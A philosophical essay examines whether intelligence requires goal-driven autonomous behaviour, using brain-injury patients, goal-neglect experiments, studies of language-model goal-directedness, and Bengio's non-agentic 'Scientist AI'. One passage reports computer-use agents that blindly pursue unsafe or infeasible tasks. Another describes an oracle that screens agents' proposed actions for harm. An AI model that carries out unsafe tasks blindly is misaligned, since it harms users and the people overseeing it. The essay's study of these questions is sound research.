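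An intellectual equivalent of the super-Spartans, who hide their pain, would be a prisoner of war who pretends for years to be too stupid to be worth questioning. Like them, he is pursuing a goal, and he probably needs considerable skill to achieve it. Such cases refute the view that intelligence is whatever observers would recognise as intelligent. They don't refute claim 1, that intelligence is nothing but goal-driven autonomous behaviour, unless the prisoner also stops pursuing goals. Nor do they affect claim 2, which says only that flexible goal-driven behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. They are a warning for claim 3, because a researcher who used the goal-driven model could badly underrate the prisoner.

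Galen Strawson went further in *Mental Reality* (1994). He imagined "weather watchers", intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who have sensations, beliefs and desires, and who take a deep interest in the local weather. They can't move or communicate, and have no disposition to do either. If such creatures are possible, claim 1 is false, even if "behaviour" is changed to "capacity for behaviour". Claim 2 is again unaffected. Claim 3 is only slightly weakened in practice, since evolution would be unlikely to produce brains that use a lot of energy but never help their owners survive.

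A defender might answer that the weather watchers' thinking counts as action. One of them could try to predict tomorrow's rain, find that her method fails in spring and invent another. This would meet James's criterion of a fixed end pursued by varied means. But if goal-driven behaviour includes unobserved thought, it no longer provides the observable evidence that made Turing's method attractive.

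### What defenders can say about the oracle

The quickest reply is that the oracle has a goal, which is to answer accurately. But if anything that can succeed or fail has a goal, so does a pocket calculator, since its sums can be right or wrong. If pursuing a goal means only producing outputs that can meet a standard, claim 1 means that intelligence is getting things right in many circumstances. That is roughly the critic's view, so the reply defends claim 1 by interpreting it in a way that the critic wouldn't dispute.

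Defenders can strengthen the reply by examining how the oracle reaches its answers. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it only appears to have goals or has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about them. An experimenter could corrupt one step of the oracle's reasoning about kidney disease. If the oracle detected an implausible dose and recalculated it, it would be keeping to its goal despite a disturbance, which an ordinary calculator with a faulty chip can't do.

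A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* similarly suggests asking whether an AI system represents itself as doing one thing in order to do another. The commenter's reasoning is that intelligent action shows skill, and a skill is a disposition to succeed intentionally. An oracle that passed these tests would be goal-driven in a real sense while answering. But all its goals could be intellectual, so this version of claim 1 gives researchers no reason to prefer tests of action to tests of understanding.

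Defenders could also reply that the oracle's goals don't count because users assign them. But a company assigns the delivery robot's goals too, so defenders would lose one of their best examples. The reply has some force, because thinking of a good question can take more intelligence than answering it. But somebody can ask the oracle which questions are worth asking, and it would presumably answer that well too.

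Defenders can also treat intelligence as a capacity for action that a system need not exercise, much as Block treated conversational intelligence as a capacity. This works well for a sleeping mathematician, but it is less convincing for the oracle, which can't deliver a parcel in its present form. Similarly, an adult who has never learnt to swim lacks the capacity to swim, even though lessons could give it to her.

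If the oracle counts as able to act because somebody could give it a program, wheels and an order, the claim becomes very weak. It amounts to saying that an intelligent system would pursue goals well if it had goals and the means to pursue them. Critics can accept this, and they will add that it is true because the system already understands so much. By the same standard, even a weather watcher would count as able to act, since we could imagine her with arms, legs and the knowledge of how to use them.

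Finally, defenders can say that they never meant the model as a definition. This reply gives up claim 1 but keeps claim 3, and it seems the best of the four. But if defenders dismiss every awkward case as a harmless simplification, nothing could count against the model. They should at least expect it to fit people and machines that have ability without pursuing goals, or pursue goals without much ability, and to do better for some purpose than accounts that leave goals out.

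### People who don't begin anything

In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, who had almost stopped doing anything of their own accord. One patient spent 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to start mowing, but moved at once when his son told him to. In 1989 the group described eight patients with damage on both sides of the brain who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities.

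*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* calls the condition "loss of psychic self-activation". Patients hardly speak or move spontaneously, lose interest in things they used to enjoy, and describe their minds as empty. External stimulation temporarily reverses the inactivity, but follow-up studies have found little lasting recovery.

These patients are probably the closest human equivalent of the oracle. A man who does nothing all morning may do well on an intelligence test in the afternoon, because the psychologist keeps giving him the next question. His score would be good evidence that intelligence doesn't require starting things oneself, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't require pursuing goals, since he has to pursue the goal of each puzzle while he solves it. He also acquired his abilities during years of ordinary active life.

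The syndrome often occurs with difficulty planning and controlling one's own thinking, although some patients have no cognitive problems. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who had lost self-activation, had such difficulties, and also confabulated, producing false memories without intending to deceive.

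Patients who lose only one ability are more informative than those who lose several, because a stroke can damage neighbouring circuits at once. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes a proposal by Levy and Dubois that apathy has emotional, cognitive and self-activating forms, each linked to different parts of the circuits between the frontal lobes and the basal ganglia. This would explain how a patient can lose the impulse to begin and still be able to plan.

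The American patient EVR still scored in the superior range on intelligence tests after surgeons removed a brain tumour and part of his frontal lobes, as Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported in 1985. But he couldn't keep a job, and he could spend hours comparing restaurants without choosing one. He could start things and reason about them, but he managed his own goals very badly. The tests didn't reveal this, perhaps because he didn't have to decide what to do next while taking them. Critics will say that EVR was still intelligent and had lost something else, while defenders will say that the tests measured too little.

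The choice of test can affect whether a patient's intelligence appears intact. In 1995 the British psychologist John Duncan and colleagues described three patients with frontal-lobe damage who had high scores on a standard IQ test but scored at least 20 points lower on a test of solving unfamiliar problems. A report that a patient's intelligence is intact may therefore mean only that he has kept the knowledge and skills he learnt before his injury.

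### People who forget what they are doing

Duncan and colleagues found better evidence for the goal-driven model in 1996. Participants watched pairs of letters and digits flash side by side, and had to read out only the letters on one side. Towards the end of each series, a plus sign meant they should read the right side from then on, and a minus sign meant the left. Some participants carried on as if no sign had appeared, although they could explain what it meant, which Duncan called goal neglect.

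Goal neglect was common among people who scored more than one standard deviation below average (an IQ below about 85) on a test of solving unfamiliar problems, and rare among people who scored above average. Patients with frontal-lobe damage also often showed it. Keeping to a goal therefore seems closely connected with general intelligence as psychologists measure it.

However, the experimenters assigned the goal, so the result concerns keeping a goal rather than forming one. Persistence may not explain much of the result either. In 2008, Duncan and colleagues found that people neglected goals more when the instructions for the whole task were more complicated, even if the part they were doing was no harder. The participants may have struggled to organise the instructions into a usable form, which is arguably a failure of understanding.

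Together, the studies of patients and of goal neglect count against the claim that an intelligent system must start things by itself. They give some support to the idea that intelligence involves keeping to a goal.

### Ability and effort in language models

Language models provide another way to separate ability from the pursuit of goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculated it as:

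goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A weak model can score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement contained a random error, so a careful model would measure every block several times. The researchers separately tested how well the model could measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task.

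Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.2 cm. The model's score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Other tasks asked models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random changes to their actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages added as distractions. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead with one measurement of each and built a poor tower.

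Goal-directedness differed from ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when told which ones to build, but they did no better than other models when they had to decide that themselves. The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on all four main tasks, and that ranking matched their task performance only weakly. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

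These results fit the critic's view that being able to do something is different from pursuing it. But the researchers measured ability by giving models smaller tasks with assigned goals. They had to assume these tasks needed less goal-directedness than the larger ones, so they didn't observe ability without any pursuit of goals. A model might also have stopped measuring because its training had taught it to finish quickly, in which case it was pursuing a second goal rather than failing to pursue any.

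Duncan's participants who failed to use a rule they understood tended to have low scores for general intelligence, whereas Everitt and colleagues found no strong relation between a model's ability and its goal-directedness. They tested only eight models, all now outdated, so the result doesn't establish much. But it suggests that the connection in people may come from how human brains work rather than from what intelligence is.

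*Just Do It!?* (2025) tested AI agents that operate computers and found the opposite combination, strong pursuit with little ability. It calls an agent blindly goal-directed if the agent pursues a task without regard for whether the task is feasible, safe or sensible. On tasks chosen to expose this fault, the agents intended to go ahead in 80.8% of cases on average. The small model LLaMA-3.2-11B intended to go ahead in 88.8% of cases but completed only 17.7% of the undesirable tasks. The paper warns against mistaking the model's incompetence for caution.

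Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals to find out why it failed. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate fully visible grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

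When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached its goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up on 17% of trips, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learnt from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction was blurred, especially for walls, but it usually showed roughly where the model and the goal were. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal properly, but with an inaccurate picture of the grid.

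Some of these matches may be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. Changing the model's activity at a single layer also failed to change its moves in the expected way, so the probe may have found information that the model wasn't using. Still, the experiment shows why an observer who sees only the moves can't tell whether a trip failed because of poor understanding or weak pursuit of the goal. A definition that treats intelligence as goal-driven behaviour combines the two.

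### Definitions that don't need self-set goals

Psychologists have measured general intelligence for over a century without asking people to set goals. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this work. But *g* describes differences between people, so it may not apply to a machine whose abilities are related in other ways.

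The French computer scientist François Chollet proposed a definition for both people and machines in 2019. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. In a much simplified form, the score for one task is:

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game. The difficulty is 60 units for both, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 20 units of experience and scores 60/(10 + 20) = 2, while the other needs 590 and scores 60/(10 + 590) = 0.1. The first is more intelligent because it learnt from less experience. Chollet's full formula averages such scores over many tasks.

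This definition uses success criteria, because someone has to decide what counts as playing well, but it doesn't require a system to set its own goals. An oracle could take Chollet's original ARC test, in which the test-taker works out the rule connecting a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from the foundation Chollet helped start, added exploration and unstated goals.

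Letting learners act can make learning much more efficient, because they can choose what to find out. For example, if you are trying to identify a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and can choose which numbers to compare it with, you can find it in 10 comparisons by halving the range each time. If somebody picks the comparison numbers at random, you will typically need more than a thousand comparisons to be certain. This supports a connection between intelligence and choosing subgoals, but it gives no reason to require self-set final goals.

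In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. The reasoning tests include planning, but no area tests whether a system forms its own goals. Gary Marcus was one of the many co-authors, but the reply he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro lists autonomous goal-directed behaviour among the original standards for AGI. The two positions are compatible if the reply only describes how AGI was originally defined, but then it doesn't show that intelligence requires autonomy.

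*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test all of them. This warning is reasonable for any list of tests, but a defender of the goal-driven model would still have to show that forming goals is one of the untested requirements.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and his colleagues proposed separating intelligence from goals in a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities where the evidence was uncertain. The system would have no lasting goals of its own. Bengio's group wanted the benefits of very capable AI without the danger that a powerful agent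 would pursue the wrong ends.

Such an oracle could also check other machines. If an AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule could block it if the probability was too high.

Bengio's system is only a proposal, and it may not work. Science involves choosing experiments as well as explaining results, and a system that chose and ran its own experiments would be acting on the world. Bengio's system could instead identify the most informative experiment and leave people to decide whether to run it. If this worked, there would be a serious alternative to claim 3, because researchers would have made progress by designing intelligence without goal-driven behaviour. The goal-driven model could still be better for building delivery robots.

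### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

*Just Do It!?* describes agents that pursue goals blindly, which suggests that an intelligent system should sometimes question its task. The Canadian cognitive scientist Luc Beaudoin develops this idea in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*. He says human-like intelligence includes the ability to generate, revise and sometimes reject goals, together with standards such as honesty and attitudes such as a liking for mathematics. Current AI systems are increasingly good at deriving subgoals from a prompt, but he thinks generating their own final goals requires a different kind of design.

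Beaudoin imagines a household robot that is vacuuming when its owner collapses. The robot stops and forms the goal of getting medical help. This isn't a subgoal of vacuuming, so he treats it as a new final goal that the robot generated. But if an engineer had told the robot always to protect its owner, it would be switching between assigned goals, like the simulated ships that had learnt from experts to rescue other ships. To show that the goal was the robot's own, one would have to know how it came to care about the owner.

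It is also unclear whether choosing good final goals is part of intelligence. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in city parks. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems, and Rawls describes him as intelligent. Most people would think he was wasting his life, but few would conclude that he was bad at mathematics or reasoning.

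Some judgements about goals do require intelligence. The man might need to work out whether he can finish a park before winter, or whether counting at night will damage his health. An oracle could help him with these questions, and could even set out the best arguments for and against spending his life counting grass. Whether it could determine that the goal was worthless depends partly on whether there are truths about what is worth wanting, which philosophers dispute.

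Beaudoin's larger proposal is that intelligence is one part of autonomous agency. An agent has to notice what matters, choose between competing motives, and cope with limited time and memory. It needs knowledge and reasoning to do these things, so agency explains why people have these abilities. He adds that minds don't lie on a single scale of intelligence, because they can combine the parts of agency in different ways.

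This reverses claim 1, that intelligence consists of goal-driven autonomous behaviour. It keeps the point, made by the model's defenders, that one should study human intelligence together with motives and action. It also allows for the oracle, because a part can sometimes work without the whole, as surgeons can keep a heart beating outside a body.
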